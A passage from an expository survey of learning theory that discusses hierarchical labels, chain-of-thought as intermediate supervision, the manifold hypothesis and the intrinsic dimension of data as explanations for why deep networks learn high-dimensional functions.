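Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, gives the learner more information by attaching many labels to each example. Some labels are simple and some are complex, and each complex label is a simple function of simpler ones. A picture might have the labels "curved line", "leaf" and "tree". Daniely proves that residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, can learn all the labels from polynomially many examples with layer-by-layer training. The algorithm works without information about which labels are simple. The output of any polynomial-size circuit belongs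 to some set of labels of this kind, so even a cryptographic function becomes learnable if the examples come with enough intermediate labels.

*Position* conjectures that chain-of-thought text, in which a language model writes out intermediate results before the final answer, has the same effect. Writing out these results would split one compositional problem into parts with few inputs, each of which is easy to learn.

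The parity of ten hidden variables shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each example also lists the steps of a running product, which goes through the 100 variables in order and either multiplies by the next variable or stays the same. A single example with x₇ = −1 then reveals whether x₇ belongs to the parity. With 14 examples, the chance that some variable is never −1 is below 1%, so 14 examples with steps can do what takes gradient descent about 10^13 examples without them. For the function built from a secret key, the steps are the intermediate keys, and two examples, one for each value of the first input bit, reveal everything needed to compute f.

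*Position* gives a more general argument for the conjecture. If each constituent of an efficiently computable function has its own training set, a learner can fit the constituents separately and connect the results. In 2023 Eran Malach proved a similar theorem for models that predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every efficiently computable function, there is a data set from which even a linear model of this kind learns to approximate it. Both theorems assume that the right data exist, and getting those data is the main difficulty. Internet text contains many worked solutions, but only for problems that somebody has already solved and explained.

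The evidence from language models is less direct. Jason Wei and co-authors found in 2022 that models reason much better when a prompt leads them to write out steps. But these models were already trained, so the improvement doesn't show that steps made anything easier to learn. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of operations in a row before producing a token. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue the calculation, and this alone could explain the improvement.

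Intermediate steps may not always be necessary, since the networks of Ren and colleagues learn a deep hierarchy from strings and labels alone. They may not always be sufficient either. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99 and the model never corrects a mistake, the whole chain is correct only about 37% of the time. *Position* lists as open questions how a model represents and selects the separate parts, and how much of the intermediate work the data must show.

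### Is it the data instead of the function?

The manifold hypothesis is another explanation for why networks succeed with many variables. If the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, the network only has to approximate f accurately there. Tang proves that for fully connected ReLU networks the dimension of the surface then replaces d in the rate, even if f has no compositional structure. For 20 variables on a three-dimensional surface, with m = 2 and constants of 1, a squared error of 0.01 takes about 3,200 examples instead of 10^12.

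Tang argues that this assumption is more useful in empirical economics because it is easier to check. We can test for a surface using only the inputs, whereas testing for compositional structure requires knowledge of f. For example, we can count the data points within a given distance of one point. On a three-dimensional surface, doubling the distance multiplies the count by about eight.

The inputs don't have to lie exactly on a surface. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression* considers normally distributed inputs that vary in every direction, but by amounts that shrink exponentially from one direction to the next. Networks then adapt to an effective dimension of order √(log n), where n is the number of training examples. For a million examples, this is about 4 if we ignore constants.

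For photographs, a low dimension alone may not be enough. Phillip Pope and co-authors estimated in 2021 that the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have a dimension between 26 and 43, far below the roughly 150,000 pixel values per image. But even for dimension 26, Tang's rate with m = 2 gives 10^15 examples for a squared error of 0.01. To reach that error with 1.2 million examples, f would need about seven bounded derivatives along the surface. This is only a rough comparison, because classifying images doesn't require an accurate value everywhere, but it suggests that a second kind of structure may also matter.

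Strings from the random hierarchy model are a clearer case. With r = 4 and 16 symbols, each label can produce 4^15, or about a billion, strings, so the inputs aren't confined to a small set. The task is learnable because of the hierarchy of rules.

A low dimension doesn't guarantee efficient learning either. A curve has dimension 1, but it can wind through a 100-dimensional cube and pass close to all 2^100 corners. Learning a function along such a curve is as hard as learning a function of 100 bits. Bobak Kiani, Jason Wang and Melanie Weber proved in 2024 that learning neural networks can remain computationally hard on surfaces of bounded curvature. Learning becomes feasible if the surface also has limited volume, or limited length for a curve, because a moderate number of examples can cover it.
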